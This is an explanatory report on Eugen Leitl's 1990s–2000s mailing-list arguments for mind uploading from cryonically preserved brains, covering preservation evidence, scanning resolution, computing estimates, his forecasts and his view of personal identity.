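# Eugen Leitl on mind uploading, brain scanning and cryonic preservation

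## What did Leitl propose, and why did it start with preserving the brain?

Eugen Leitl (Eugene in his earlier posts) is a German chemist and computer specialist who argued on internet mailing lists, from the 1990s on, that a dead person could live again as a computer model built from a scan of their brain. Such a model is called an upload, as is the act of making one. It would use whole-brain emulation, a computer model that reproduces how a particular brain works from its parts and their connections. Leitl tied the idea to cryonics, the storage of legally dead people at very low temperature in the hope of later revival, and he thought money should go first to preserving the brain well.

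According to the Brain Preservation Foundation's short biography, *Eugen Leitl*, he earned a first degree in chemistry and biochemistry in Munich in 1996 and a master's in chemistry and polymer science in Moscow in 1998. From October 1998 to October 2000, he worked as a chemist at 21st Century Medicine, a company that studies how to preserve organs by cooling them, and its sister firm Critical Care Research. He also co-wrote a paper on synthetic ice blockers, additives that help tissue cool without freezing. He was therefore writing about his employer's field when he urged others in 1999 to fund brain preservation.

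Most of the argument took place on the Extropians list, the email forum of a Californian movement whose members hoped that technology would overcome ageing, death and the limits of human intelligence. SL4, which the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky founded in the early 2000s, was a smaller list for discussing smarter-than-human minds. Brief searches of SL4 and of CryoNet, a cryonics list, turned up nothing by Leitl on preservation. Leitl did not present uploading as his own invention. In *Don't Forget To Upload The ENS* (July 2001), he wrote that list members had repeatedly mapped the problem together, and he named *Summa Technologiae*, by the Polish writer Stanislaw Lem, as a forerunner.

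Leitl came to the idea through science fiction. In a reply on *minduploading.org*, Leitl (2002) recalled growing up on cybernetics and Stanisław Lem, and working out as a teenager that uploading might be feasible, would need molecular circuitry and "would be best done in frozen state". He first learned that others were acting on the same idea from Charles Platt's 1991 novel *The Silicon Man*, whose acknowledgements mention Alcor, an American cryonics provider.

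### Freeze, slice, scan

In *The race between Nanotechnology and AI*, posted on 25 July 1999, Leitl described two ways to make an upload. The first was to vitrify a brain with as little distortion as possible and then scan it destructively. Vitrifying tissue means loading it with protective chemicals and cooling it so that it turns to glass without forming ice. A destructive scan reads the structure by a method that uses up the tissue, such as slicing it or wearing it away layer by layer. The second was to have between a million and a billion nanomachines work inside a living person's skull and carry out the upload gradually. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, so each machine would have to serve between 86 and 86,000 of them. Leitl did not explain in the post what the machines would do.

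Nobody could build such machines in 1999 or can today, so the remaining option was to work from a preserved brain. By September Leitl was calling this procedure "freeze, slice, scan" (FSS), and he described it as the lowest-tech approach to uploading. The outline was widely known among people interested in the subject. The web page *Uploading by the Microtome Procedure* describes making a brain solid with paraffin or by freezing, cutting it into very thin slices, imaging them with something like an electron microscope, and rebuilding the brain as circuitry in a computer. It also ranks this as the proposal that needs the least new technology.

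On 1 September 1999, in *Singularity?* (1999), Leitl named brain vitrification as one of the best projects to fund, provided the method did not need "fractal cooling channel plumbing in vivo". In vitrification, tissue turns to glass only if it cools faster than ice crystals can form and grow. The middle of a large organ cools slowly because its heat has to pass through the surrounding tissue, and the time needed rises roughly with the square of the thickness. A branching network of coolant channels through the brain could speed this up, and is presumably the plumbing Leitl had in mind. Leitl instead wanted a protective mixture so resistant to ice that slow cooling would be enough.

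Robert Bradbury, another list member, would have put the money into interfaces between the living brain and outside computers. He told Leitl that vitrification was unlikely to do him as much good unless he was taking a very pessimistic view. Leitl replied in the same thread (1999) that he was taking exactly that view, because with personal survival at stake, "assuming a worst-case scenario is the only prudent approach". He added that the work was cheap for what it might yield and that only two organisations, Alcor and the Cryonics Institute, then offered cryonics. He also said that nobody in the civilized world was doing the work, which is hard to take literally given where he worked. He thought brain interfaces would be much harder to build than Bradbury supposed. A useful implant would require inserting something like a million inert wires into a soft, half-floating brain, and an adult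 would then need drugs, not yet invented, to make the brain as adaptable as a toddler's.

Leitl wanted to start with freezing because he thought people more or less knew how to tackle the slicing and scanning, so a small budget would go furthest on the remaining step. He also expected a race between uploads and machine intelligence, and thought even a slim chance of uploads coming first was worth having.

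The worst-case argument for preservation is a good one, because an interface helps only people who are alive when it arrives, and preservation is the only option under discussion that could help someone who dies before then. But worst-case planning should also assume that cooling ruins the brain's fine structure, which would make storage useless. The argument therefore supports funding research on better methods, as Leitl wanted, more strongly than it supports trusting the methods then in use.

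### Why a stored patient might be easier to upload than to revive

In July 2001, a list member who posted as Reason wrote that he had once thought replacing a brain would be easier than reversing its decay, but had since become more hopeful about maintaining the original. In *life extension advocacy plans*, Leitl (2001) asked Reason whether he expected not to die. Leitl judged biological revival "rather demanding" for someone already in a dewar, the insulated flask in which cryonics companies keep their patients, and thought uploading would be distinctly easier.

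Leitl did not explain why, but the reasoning is fairly easy to infer. Biological revival requires repairing the damage from storage, curing whatever killed the patient, and restoring an enormous number of cells to working order together. A scan requires only that the tissue's structure still be readable, which is possible even when the tissue is far too damaged to live.

Ralph Merkle, a computer scientist and longtime advocate of cryonics, later laid out the options in more detail. Merkle (2018), in *Revival of Alcor Patients*, distinguishes three:

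- In situ repair. Robots about two microns across tunnel through the frozen blood vessels, assess each region, and mend the tissue where it lies. Regions in good condition finish their repairs after warming.
- Scan-and-restore. A scan records the position and type of every atom, computers work out what the undamaged brain looked like, and a machine builds the patient again from that description.
- Scan to whole-brain emulation. The scan ends in a running computer model, which is Leitl's plan.

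Merkle does not rank these as Leitl did, though some of his points favour Leitl's order. In situ repair depends on finding intact blood vessels to tunnel through, and for badly damaged brains Merkle would turn to scanning. He also argues that it would be unethical to try a revival protocol on a patient before testing it on simulations and emulations, which means working emulations would have to come before biological revival. However, a rebuilt brain would run by itself once warm, because the laws of physics already govern how its neurons behave, while an emulation runs only if somebody understands that behaviour well enough to program it. Uploading replaces the repair of the body with a problem in neuroscience, and it is not obvious that this makes the whole job "distinctly" easier.

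### The scrambling worry

Leitl wanted to fund brain preservation but was uneasy about it. On 4 June 2001, during an argument with him about personal identity, Lee Corbin suggested that a brain frozen almost to absolute zero could in principle start again from that state. Leitl (2001), in *uploads, identity, etc*, called this a pure thought experiment. He wrote that freezing scrambles the ultrastructure, the cell detail too small to see with an ordinary light microscope, including synapses. He held that some of the scrambling was provably irreversible. New techniques might deal with part of it, but the rest was a matter of physics. He considered it an open question whether the scrambling affected how a brain works. He was worried, and did "not understand the relatively laidback attitude of most cryonicists".

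The post contains no proof. Strictly speaking, damage is irreversible when two different arrangements of synapses would end up as the same debris, because no future technology could then recover the original arrangement. Stretching or squashing brain tissue, however badly, does not by itself meet that condition.

There was already evidence for this worry. In *Effect of Human Cryopreservation Protocol on the Ultrastructure of the Canine Brain*, Darwin and colleagues (1995) reported capillaries torn away from the surrounding tissue, insulation unravelling from nerve fibres, and cell membranes and synapses turned to amorphous debris. According to the review *Cryopreservation of the Brain*, a longer and gentler infusion of protectant left the dogs' brains in noticeably better condition, although some damage remained.

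Mike Darwin, who led that study and once ran Alcor, has since become one of the sharper critics of optimism about frozen brains. Darwin (2026), in *Decompacting Identity*, revisits a 1982–83 experiment in which he and his colleagues left cats without blood flow for 30 minutes at body temperature and about 24 hours on ice, then perfused them with glycerol (pumped it through the blood vessels) and froze them in liquid nitrogen. After thawing, some patches of cortex still had visible synapses among the tears, while others looked like tissue from a blender. Darwin cautions that nobody knows what such tissue looks like while it is still frozen, so thawing may have done some of the harm. Images of rabbit cortex prepared without thawing suggest that ice may stretch the tissue between crystals without cutting it, but they are too coarse to show whether membranes and synapses survive. He also reports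 that almost all cryonics patients today, however treated, have significant ice in some regions of the brain, and that a significant minority have it extensively. Leitl's doubt about those regions remains largely unresolved.

Vitrification seems to preserve tissue better than freezing does, at least in thin slices. Pichugin, Fahy and Morin (2006), in *Cryopreservation of rat hippocampal slices by vitrification*, found severe damage in frozen slices and generally good to excellent structure in vitrified ones. The vitrified slices also had a potassium-to-sodium ratio, a sign of living membranes, at 91 to 108% of that in untreated slices. In the mouse study *Functional recovery of the adult murine hippocampus after cryopreservation by vitrification* (2026), slices from the hippocampus, a region that memory depends on, worked again after warming. Their ultrastructure was normal, as were the number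 and length of their dendritic spines (the small outgrowths that carry many synapses). If tissue works again, any scrambling did not matter for the functions that returned. This answers Leitl's concern, though only for slices a fraction of a millimetre thick.

In a whole brain, the protectant has to arrive through the blood vessels. Water crosses their walls faster than the protectant does, so the tissue loses water and the brain shrinks, often to half its weight or less. Gregory Fahy, chief scientist at Leitl's former employer, and colleagues (2026) worked on this problem in *Ultrastructural and Histological Cryopreservation of Mammalian Brains by Vitrification*. They perfused whole rabbit brains with a protectant called M22, vitrified them, warmed them and only then fixed them for the microscope. They saw no ice damage, but the shrinkage distorted and hid the anatomy. When they partly washed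 out the M22 before fixing, the brains swelled again and well-defined features reappeared. Washing out more caused new damage, which they attribute to osmotic injury and think is preventable.

The same paper has the most direct evidence on a human patient. Stephen Coles, whom *Dr. Gregory Fahy on major evidence for human cryopreservation* identifies as the donor, had agreed before his death in December 2014 that researchers could take samples of his brain. Although the brain had been short of oxygen for two days before legal death and perfusion began some three hours after it, the pieces of cortex formed no ice on cooling or warming. Under the electron microscope, the cells and synapses looked dehydrated but mostly intact. Partial rehydration restored the large cortical neurons to their normal shapes.

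These results are encouraging, but they come from one man's brain. The samples were small pieces of cortex, and small pieces cool much faster than a whole brain. The researchers examined the rehydrated human tissue only by light microscopy, which cannot resolve synapses. They also did not follow individual nerve fibres through a block of tissue, the test that would matter most for scanning a connectome, the map of all the neurons in a brain and the synapses that join them. Fahy and colleagues conclude that vitrification can preserve human brains with most of the ultrastructure intact. The images support that conclusion for Coles's cortex, but do not settle whether it holds for the deeper parts of his brain or for other patients.

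### Fixing the brain first

Chemical fixation is another way to keep the brain's structure in place, using chemicals such as glutaraldehyde to cross-link the tissue's proteins. In his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*, K. Eric Drexler proposed fixing a brain and then vitrifying it, as the overview *21st Century Medicine's Aldehyde-Stabilized Cryopreservation* notes. The idea was therefore available when Leitl wrote in 1999, but his posts from that year do not take it up. He was following the subject by July 2012, when he forwarded Goldstein's *The Strange Neuroscience of Immortality* (2012) to several mailing lists. It is a magazine article about the neuroscientist Kenneth Hayworth's hopes of preservation and uploading.

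The only comment by Leitl on fixation found for this report is a line from October 2013, which others quoted on extropy-chat, the successor to the Extropians list: "Perfusion by diffusion works only on cm^3 scale systems" (preserved in More, 2013). A brain that soaks in fixative from the outside will rot in the middle before the chemical gets there. In the same thread, *Another step towards uploading*, Rafal Smigrodzki had pointed out, in a passage that Clark (2013) answers, that laboratory animals receive the fixative alive, whereas cryonics patients typically wait many hours without circulation, after which fluids reach the brain poorly. Freezing at least stops further decay, while a badly fixed brain decomposes at room temperature.

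John Clark proposed cutting the brain into slices a centimetre thick. Anders Sandberg, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, replied that a fresh brain has the consistency of stringy toothpaste and that any cutting would do massive damage, which is why anatomists soak a brain for two weeks or more before sectioning it. He thought it would be better to send the fixative in through the blood vessels.

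Later measurements support what Leitl said about speed. Garrood, Keberle and colleagues (2026), in *Cryopreservation of aldehyde-fixed whole brains*, soaked whole human brains in cryoprotectant and tracked its spread by CT scan. The cryoprotectant took about ten months to spread evenly, according to an earlier version of the paper, *Aldehyde-based cryopreservation of whole brains*. The brains could be left that long only because they were already fixed.

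Many cryonicists had a different objection. De Wolf (2013), in *Chemical Brain Preservation and Human Suspended Animation*, argued that fixation gives up on viability because researchers cannot test a fixed brain for function or reverse the fixation, whereas a cryopreserved brain can still be scanned or fixed later. This objection matters a great deal to anyone who hopes for biological revival, but it should matter much less to Leitl, whose plan destroys the tissue anyway. Hayworth (2018), in *Vitrifying the Connectomic Self*, reaches the same conclusion. He dismisses biological revival as dubious and recommends glutaraldehyde because it preserves the brain's information better than any other known method.

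The best evidence for his position comes from a rabbit experiment. On 25 September 2015 Hayworth and the writer Michael Shermer watched a team at 21st Century Medicine perfuse a live rabbit with glutaraldehyde and then with cryoprotectant. The brain was stored overnight at −135 °C as a glassy solid. The Brain Preservation Foundation's *Aldehyde Stabilized Cryopreserved Rabbit Brain Evaluation Images* records that, after warming, Hayworth imaged three blocks of tissue in three dimensions, two from the cortex and one from the striatum, deeper in the brain. He also took two-dimensional survey images of other regions. Synapses were crisp, and he could trace nerve fibres from one image to the next. This is much stronger evidence about connections than any from vitrification alone. However, the three blocks were small and came from a single brain, the rabbit's heart was still beating when the fixative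 went in, and Hayworth, who did the imaging, is the president of the foundation that was offering a prize for the result.

The rabbit was alive when the procedure began, but a human patient would already be dead. More recent work has tried to address this difference. In a 2026 study, researchers preserved a whole pig brain with a protocol meant to suit human patients after physician-assisted death. Future Timeline (2026) reports that perfusion must begin quickly enough, and the developers put the limit at about twelve minutes after death. A planned death in a prepared room can meet that limit, but an ordinary cryonics case, with a heart attack at home or a long wait for the standby team, will not. The rabbit and pig results do not apply to people already in storage who received no fixative.

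### Whether the structure holds the person's memories

Leitl had left open whether the scrambled detail matters for how a brain works. For uploading, the answer depends largely on where long-term memory is stored. Some fine structure is evidently dispensable. Dendritic spines in the hippocampus disappear in the cold and return in the same places on warming, and patients cooled during surgery until their brains show no electrical activity wake with their memories.

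Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie (2025, *What are memories made of?*) surveyed 312 neuroscientists in 2024, of whom 33 had published on the physical traces of memory and 279 came from a computational neuroscience conference. Of those who answered, 70.5% agreed that long-term memories consist primarily of lasting changes in connections and synaptic strengths rather than molecular detail. Fewer (45.6%) thought it possible, even in theory, to read a specific memory from a static snapshot of a brain, and 32.1% disagreed.

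The survey then asked about a laboratory animal's brain preserved by the rabbit method, assuming everything had gone well. The median respondent gave a 41% chance that it would retain enough information to decode at least some long-term memories, but the answers cluster around 75% and around 10%, and few people seem to hold a view in between. The median estimate for an emulation that reproduces the animal's memory behaviour was 40%. It rose to 62% if researchers had recorded from the animal's brain cells during life, which no cryonics patient can offer. Most respondents also thought that a scanner would have to identify individual biomolecules in at least some places. An electron micrograph of intact synapses does not establish that those molecules are still in place.

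These are opinions from a small part of the field, since only 12.1% of the memory specialists and 7.3% of the conference group responded. Kendziorra works for a foundation devoted to biostasis, the wider field that includes cryonics. The invitations mentioned only the neuroscience of memory, though, which should have limited how many enthusiasts responded. The specialists were less optimistic, with a median of 30% against the conference group's 50%, but there were so few of them that the difference could be due to chance. Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues left the realistic case, a donor whose brain has gone some time without blood, to a later study.

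## How finely must a brain be scanned, and how much computing would an upload need?

In August 2001 a list member who posted as stencil objected that copying a mind would mean recording the body's hormones and their receptors along with the brain. Leitl replied that one could scan all of it. He proposed alternating a cryogenic atomic force microscope with "abrasive stages", and thought the method looked scalable.

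An atomic force microscope drags a sharp tip across a surface, line by line. The tip sits on a springy arm, and a laser beam reflected off the arm records how far it bends. This gives a height map of the surface but shows nothing beneath it. Leitl gave only an outline of the method, but the machine would presumably map the top of a frozen block, grind off a thin layer, map the fresh surface, and repeat until the block was gone. The stacked maps would form a three-dimensional image. Deep cold helps because it keeps the tissue hard and still.

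Leitl promised that microscopes could scan the entire body, if required, at a resolution finer than a single molecule. He noted that such microscopes could even pick out the atoms in table salt, but called that "real overkill". He gave no reason, but one is that the brain's fine structures are much larger than atoms. The thinnest nerve fibres are some tens of nanometres across and the gap at a synapse is about 20 nanometres, while atoms in a solid sit a few tenths of a nanometre apart. The number of voxels (three-dimensional pixels) also grows with the cube of the resolution. A human brain comes to about 10²¹ voxels at 10 nanometres, and 125,000 times as many at 0.2 nanometres. Even the coarser scan would fill 2 to 2.8 zettabytes (a zettabyte is a billion terabytes) before compression, according to *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, a review of the field by Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues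 (2025).

The weak point is speed. A single tip reading a million points a second, which is fast for such an instrument, would need about 30 million years to read 10²¹ points. Finishing in one year would take some 30 million tips in parallel, so the proposal depends heavily on the method being "scalable". In 1997 Leitl had been more guarded about destructive scanning in general: "It won't be quick, it won't be pretty, but it will probably work."

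Other tools have since made the layer-by-layer idea work on small pieces of tissue. *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), a roadmap that grew out of an Oxford workshop Leitl attended, describes a machine that uses an ion beam to strip 30 to 50 nanometres off a plastic-embedded block. An electron microscope then images the new face at a resolution of 5 nanometres or better, and the cycle repeats for hundreds of layers. The block's face is only about a tenth of a millimetre wide.

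### Brain imaging in 2025 and 2026

Electron microscopy has produced nearly all the existing maps that show synapses. It resolves details a few nanometres across, but it is slow and reveals little about which molecules are present. Expansion microscopy swells the tissue in a gel until a light microscope can see the detail. Zanichelli and colleagues put its best effective resolution at about 20 nanometres, enough to trace the dense wiring of mouse cortex. The method also preserves labels on particular proteins. Faster versions have imaged entire mouse brains, but at lower resolution. X-ray microscopes can image whole brains at the level of cells, but have resolved details smaller than 40 nanometres only under special laboratory conditions.

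No one can yet image a whole mammalian brain at synaptic resolution fast enough to be practical. Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer*, cites a 2023 Wellcome Trust estimate that imaging a mouse brain would take 20 electron microscopes about five years. A human brain has 2,000 to 3,600 times the volume, so imaging one with the same equipment would take at least 200,000 microscope-years. The Wellcome estimate put the cost of imaging the mouse brain at $200–300 million and of human proofreading of the traced neurons at $7–21 billion. Newer AI methods have since cut key error rates by a factor of ten or more, which brings the cost of proofreading down to roughly that of imaging.

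Scanning the brain's wiring requires a resolution of 10 to 20 nanometres, and Leitl was right that atomic resolution is unnecessary for that. The chemical requirement may be harder to meet. Most of the neuroscientists surveyed in 2024 thought a scan would need to identify individual biomolecules in places, and a height map is a poor way to do that.

### The estimate of January 1997

On 6 January 1997 Leitl (1997), in *UPLOAD*, worked out what a computer would need to run the result:

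- 10¹¹ neurons with 10⁴ synapses each make 10¹⁵ synapses.
- Each synapse takes 100 operations per millisecond, or 10⁵ per second. The whole brain therefore takes 10²⁰ operations per second.
- Each synapse takes 50 bits to describe, so a neuron takes half a megabit. Leitl rounded this up to one megabit, which gives 10¹⁷ bits for the brain, or about 12.5 petabytes (a petabyte is a thousand terabytes).

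He then estimated the 1997 hardware this would require. A PC of the time could fetch at best 10⁸ words a second from memory, so running the upload in real time would take 10¹² PCs, and one PC would need 32,000 years to simulate one second. Enough memory chips to hold the data, at the best laboratory density, would weigh 50 tons and draw 100 megawatts. By a very optimistic estimate, 1,000 future chips with features one nanometre wide might be enough. (At the ten terabits per chip he assumed, it should be 10,000.) He ended by hinting at cryonics, since anyone hoping to be uploaded would evidently have to wait.

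The 100 operations are the least certain number here, because Leitl did not derive them, and the total changes in proportion to them. The 50 bits are better supported. In September 1996 Leitl had described a synapse with a 32-bit number for the neuron it connects to, plus eight bits each for that neuron's class and the synapse's strength, delay and type. That makes 64 bits, but he added it up to 56 and rounded to 60. He then multiplied by 10,000 synapses, got 60 kilobits, and apologised for his earlier claim of a megabit per neuron. The correct product is 600 kilobits, so the earlier "garbage" estimate was not far off.

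### Clark's thousandth of a bit

Clark (1997), in *UPLOAD*, replied within hours that 50 bits per synapse was far too high. He estimated 0.001 bit per synapse and 10¹¹ or 10¹² bits for the whole brain, which would fit on an ordinary laptop today. A synapse can store an average of a thousandth of a bit if it belongs to a group of a thousand that always change together, since the whole group then stores one bit.

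The next day Clark (1997) cited as evidence a paper by Erin Schuman and Daniel Madison in *Science* of 28 January 1994. As Clark reported it, the paper showed that when a synapse grows stronger it releases nitric oxide, which spreads to many neighbouring synapses and strengthens them too. If memories are stored in the strength of synapses, changing the information in one would then disturb the others, and counting each synapse as a separate store would greatly overestimate how much a brain can remember.

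Leitl had allowed that his own figure might be too high, but thought Clark's was "drastically too low". He doubted that evolution would build so precise a structure to hold so little information. Clark retorted that evolution is slow and stupid and had botched the job. Leitl gave a better answer on 8 January. He wrote that nitric oxide had a limited range and was only one of many signalling chemicals. More importantly, he said, most of his 50 bits encoded the address of the neuron at the other end, not the strength of the synapse. He then raised his estimate to 64 bits.

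The arithmetic supports him. An address of *n* bits can distinguish 2ⁿ neurons. Since 2³⁶ is about 6.9 × 10¹⁰ and 2³⁷ is about 1.4 × 10¹¹, identifying one neuron out of 10¹¹ takes 37 bits, which leaves 13 of the original 50 for everything else. A more efficient code can save about 12 bits per synapse, even if the wiring is otherwise random, by dropping the order in which a neuron's 10,000 targets are listed, which carries no information. Most connections are also local, as Leitl had noted in 1996, so shorter relative addresses would often be enough. But whatever nitric oxide does, the wiring alone comes to 10¹⁶ bits even at 10 bits per address, ten thousand times Clark's upper figure.

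Leitl and Clark were mostly measuring different things. Leitl was estimating the size of an accurate representation of the brain, and had written in 1996 that he had "no idea, what a human brain can store". Clark (1997) said on 11 January that his own claim was about the storage capacity of memory. An accurate representation of a brain can require much more data than the brain's memory holds.

Some of the disagreement was real, however. When Anders Sandberg objected that shared memory between synapses would not lower the requirements for uploading, Clark (1997) asked why not, and suggested replacing 100 synapses with one. That might work in a finished upload, but someone would first have to scan all 100 and establish that they were interchangeable, which Leitl called another nontrivial pass over the data. Leitl's plan starts from a scan, so it has to allow for the larger number. Clark's figure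 also looks low as a measure of memory. The theoretical estimates that Sandberg and Bostrom collect run from 0.25 to 5 bits per synapse, and even the lowest is 250 times his.

### How much biology to simulate

The number of operations depends mostly on how much of a neuron's internal workings the program has to simulate. In March 1997 Sandberg guessed at 100 parameters per synapse, or 10¹⁷ state variables in total, and estimated the computing at 10²⁶ operations per second, a million times Leitl's figure. The figure of 10²⁶ follows if each variable is updated every millisecond and may depend on all the million or so others in the same neuron. Sandberg called it a very rough estimate.

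In the same reply, Leitl agreed that an upload would not have to account for every ion channel (the pores that let charged atoms through a neuron's membrane) or every packet of neurotransmitter. But he maintained that realistically simulating a given physical system takes some minimum amount of work, which might be high for a mammal's brain. He also thought that finding a compact substitute for a piece of circuitry would require first running a detailed emulation of it, then evolving simpler versions to match.

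Billy Brown, another list member, was more hopeful in 1998. He argued that simulating every molecule was possible in principle but far too slow, so the simulation should work at the level of the cell. Biologists would learn how a neuron behaves, program a model of it, and experiment to find which processes it could omit. The simplified model should run on a few hundred MIPS (million instructions per second) at most, and a whole brain on about 10¹⁰ MIPS.

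Brown's optimistic total is inconsistent with his figure per neuron. At 300 MIPS each, 10¹¹ neurons need 3 × 10¹³ MIPS, which is 3,000 times his total. The total allows only 0.1 MIPS per neuron. He may have meant the few hundred MIPS as a maximum, far above what a typical neuron needs, but he did not say so. Taken at face value, his figure per neuron gives 3 × 10¹⁹ instructions per second, which is within a factor of about three of Leitl's estimate.

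The 2008 roadmap sorts such estimates by level of detail. For a network of simple spiking neurons, Sandberg and Bostrom give 10¹⁸ operations per second, although the factors they list multiply to 10¹⁹. For electrophysiology, which divides each neuron into compartments and tracks the currents in them, they give 10²². They thought this level of detail might well be enough. More recently, *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, the web edition of a review by Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), estimates that emulating a human brain would take about 10¹⁹ operations per second and 1 to 3 petabytes.

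| Estimate | What it covers | Operations per second | Storage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leitl, 1997 | Every synapse, in 1 ms steps | 10²⁰ | 12.5 petabytes |
| Clark, 1997 | Contents of memory | – | 0.0001 petabytes or less |
| Sandberg, 1997 | 100 variables per synapse | 10²⁶ | 10¹⁷ variables |
| Brown, 1998 | Simplified neurons | 10¹⁶ | – |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008 | Spiking neurons | 10¹⁸ | 8 petabytes |
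| Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008 | Electrophysiology | 10²² | 10 petabytes |
| Zanichelli and colleagues, 2025 | Human-scale simulation | 10¹⁹ | 1–3 petabytes |

Leitl's storage figure has held up well. His computing figure falls in the middle of a range that is still wide because nobody knows which level is needed. The requirements for the roadmap's two levels alone differ by a factor of 10,000.

### The forecast of April 2002

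In April 2002 a list member called William suggested that mind uploading might arrive by 2020 or 2030. Leitl thought this far too soon. By 2020, he wrote, "We will certainly slay the mighty worm C. elegans", and perhaps get as far as the fruit fly. He would not bet on an individually accurate mouse by 2030, but he would not bet much against it either. He said there was "no way" people would be uploaded by 2030, and that even the hardware would not be ready.

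To assess this, one has to distinguish the connectome from the emulation, which must run and behave like the original for the same internal reasons.

Leitl was certain about the worm *C. elegans*, but he was wrong, as there was still no faithful emulation of it in 2020. The worm has only about 300 neurons, and biologists had published its connectome in 1986, sixteen years before he wrote. One of the most advanced models since, BAAIWorm (2024), covers 136 of the neurons and reproduces a single behaviour, zigzagging towards an attractive chemical. Its makers checked their model neurons against electrical recordings from just five real ones.

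The reason for the miss matters for his whole plan, because a scan that recorded only the wiring would not capture all the signaling between neurons. Zanichelli and colleagues describe an experiment that measured how signals pass between 23,433 pairs of worm neurons. The signals often took routes that the wiring did not predict, because neurons also release chemicals that act outside synapses.

For the fruit fly, "maybe" was about right for mapping the brain but too early for emulating it. Researchers had mapped about half of one fly's brain by 2020 and a complete adult brain in 2024. *5 amazing visuals show how the male fruit fly’s brain map is advancing neuroscience* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026) presented a map of a male fly's whole brain and central nervous system in September 2026.

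Eon Systems has connected a simulated fruit fly brain to a virtual body. In the demonstration, the fly follows taste cues to food, stops to groom off virtual dust, and eats. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reported that the emulated brain was complete, but the company's *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) describes a much more limited system. The brain model has about 140,000 neurons wired according to the connectome. Each one adds up its inputs, slowly leaks charge, and fires when it passes a threshold. Every 15 milliseconds the program reads a handful of the more than 1,000 neurons that carry commands from brain to body, and uses them to set things like speed and turning. The leg movements come from separate controllers trained to imitate real flies, and the team chose by hand how strongly each neuron steers them. Vision has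 almost no effect on what the fly does, and learning and hormones are largely missing.

The wiring evidently accounts for some of the fly's behavior, since the same brain model had already predicted feeding and grooming responses without a body. But a fly that cannot learn and does not generate its own walk is not an emulation in Leitl's sense. The release of the male connectome set off a wave of hobby projects, including a fly that played a video game. Mineault (2026) then wrote in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* that "we have not uploaded flies". Most of the demonstrations whose code he could find did not run the full loop from sensation to movement.

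The largest densely mapped piece of mouse brain is a cubic millimetre of visual cortex, with about 120,000 of the brain's roughly 70 million neurons. Current projects aim for 10 cubic millimetres, or 2 to 3% of the brain. An individually accurate mouse emulation by 2030 now looks very unlikely, and Leitl could safely have bet against it. He was plainly right about people. The largest human sample is also about a cubic millimetre, with 104 neurons fully proofread, and the Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* puts a human emulation a few decades away.

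### Would today's computers be big enough?

The hardware forecast is harder to score. El Capitan, the supercomputer that led the world ranking in late 2025, manages about 1.8 × 10¹⁸ high-precision operations per second, roughly a fiftieth of Leitl's 10²⁰. The largest AI data centres are bigger. Consider 200,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra chips, a number within reach of the biggest sites in 2026:

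- **Memory.** Each chip holds 288 gigabytes, so together they hold about 58 petabytes, more than four times what Leitl asked for.
- **Arithmetic.** On the low-precision matrix sums used in AI, they reach about 5 × 10²⁰ operations per second and pass his mark. On ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, which suits a neuron simulation better, they reach about a sixth of it.
- **Bandwidth.** Reading all 12.5 petabytes once every millisecond takes 1.25 × 10¹⁹ bytes per second. At about 8 terabytes per second per chip, the cluster delivers an eighth of that.

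The last comparison favors the machine. Leitl's count of PCs assumed a new memory access for every operation, which would leave the cluster short by a factor of hundreds, and signals between chips travel even more slowly. But most neurons are quiet most of the time, as Clark had pointed out to Leitl in 1996, so a program that processes a synapse only when a signal arrives could cut the traffic many times over. Leitl had assumed the worst case because nobody knew how neurons encode information.

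By Leitl's specification, 2026 hardware can't quite run a human upload in real time, though it could run one more slowly. By the 2025 estimate of 10¹⁹ operations and 1 to 3 petabytes, the raw capacity already exists. Leitl saw "no way" that the hardware would be ready by 2030, which will probably prove too pessimistic unless emulation needs far more biological detail than he assumed.

He also misjudged which shortage would matter most. The summary *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) names experimental data as the main barrier, ahead of hardware and algorithms. A hobbyist's page, *Fly Rig Anatomy* (2026), describes a model of all 166,700 neurons in the male fly's nervous system running faster than real time on one consumer graphics card. Emulating the worm would take far less computing, but no one has yet done it faithfully.

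## Would the upload be the same person?

With a good enough scan and a big enough computer, the upload would remember being the patient. A copy of someone still alive would also remember being that person, and the Extropians disagreed about whether either would be the same person as the original. Leitl thought the matter was simple. Most of his posts on it date from May to July 2001. In an early one, which Harvey Newstrom quoted on 31 May, he complained that the list had solved the problem about five years before.

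### One person until the copies differ

Leitl treated a person as a process whose state changes step by step according to fixed rules. In symbols (not his), s(t+1) = F(s(t), i(t)), where s is the complete state of the modelled brain, i is the input from its senses, and F is the set of rules. If F is deterministic, two copies that start in the same state and receive the same input will always stay the same. Leitl counted them as identical as long as a bit-by-bit comparison found no difference. In most systems, including human minds, he expected a one-bit difference to grow until the copies were very different. He called the point where they diverge a fork, after which they are two people.

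A list member who posted as Emlyn objected that two processes in perfect lockstep on a dual-processor machine are still two instances of one program. Leitl (2001) replied that only an external label, such as a process number, distinguishes them, and that the label doesn't affect what either copy thinks. If the program reads the label, the copies compute different things and have forked. Perfect lockstep requires identical input and a deterministic machine that corrects its own errors, so Leitl considered it rather irrelevant in practice, where almost any two running copies will be two people.

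Leitl distinguished a backup from a running copy, calling it a static image and a "you-potential". He preferred the term "checkpoint", meaning a record of someone's state from which the process can restart. Restarting it continues the same person if the original has died, but creates a second individual if the original is still alive.

### Why he would scan the dead but not copy the living

On 1 June 2001 Leitl told Rafal Smigrodzki that he had no problem with a destructive copy, because the original was dead anyway. He did see a problem with running several clones, or with scanning a living person and leaving the original in place. Running a dead patient's scan once creates no fork. If a living person was copied, Leitl held that only the two resulting people could decide what happened next. He would refuse to be terminated, but might agree to merge with the other copy if the fork was recent.

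The next day Leitl gave a blunter reason, which was that the only alternative for someone already in a dewar was a grave. This argument doesn't depend on a theory of identity, because a person with nothing to lose may as well gamble that the upload will be them. But it works only if the patient can't be saved any other way. On 3 June Leitl described a frozen brain as an interruption, after which the person could resume either biologically or as an upload. If biological revival is possible, the patient does have something to lose. The argument therefore rests on his belief that biological revival would be much harder than uploading.

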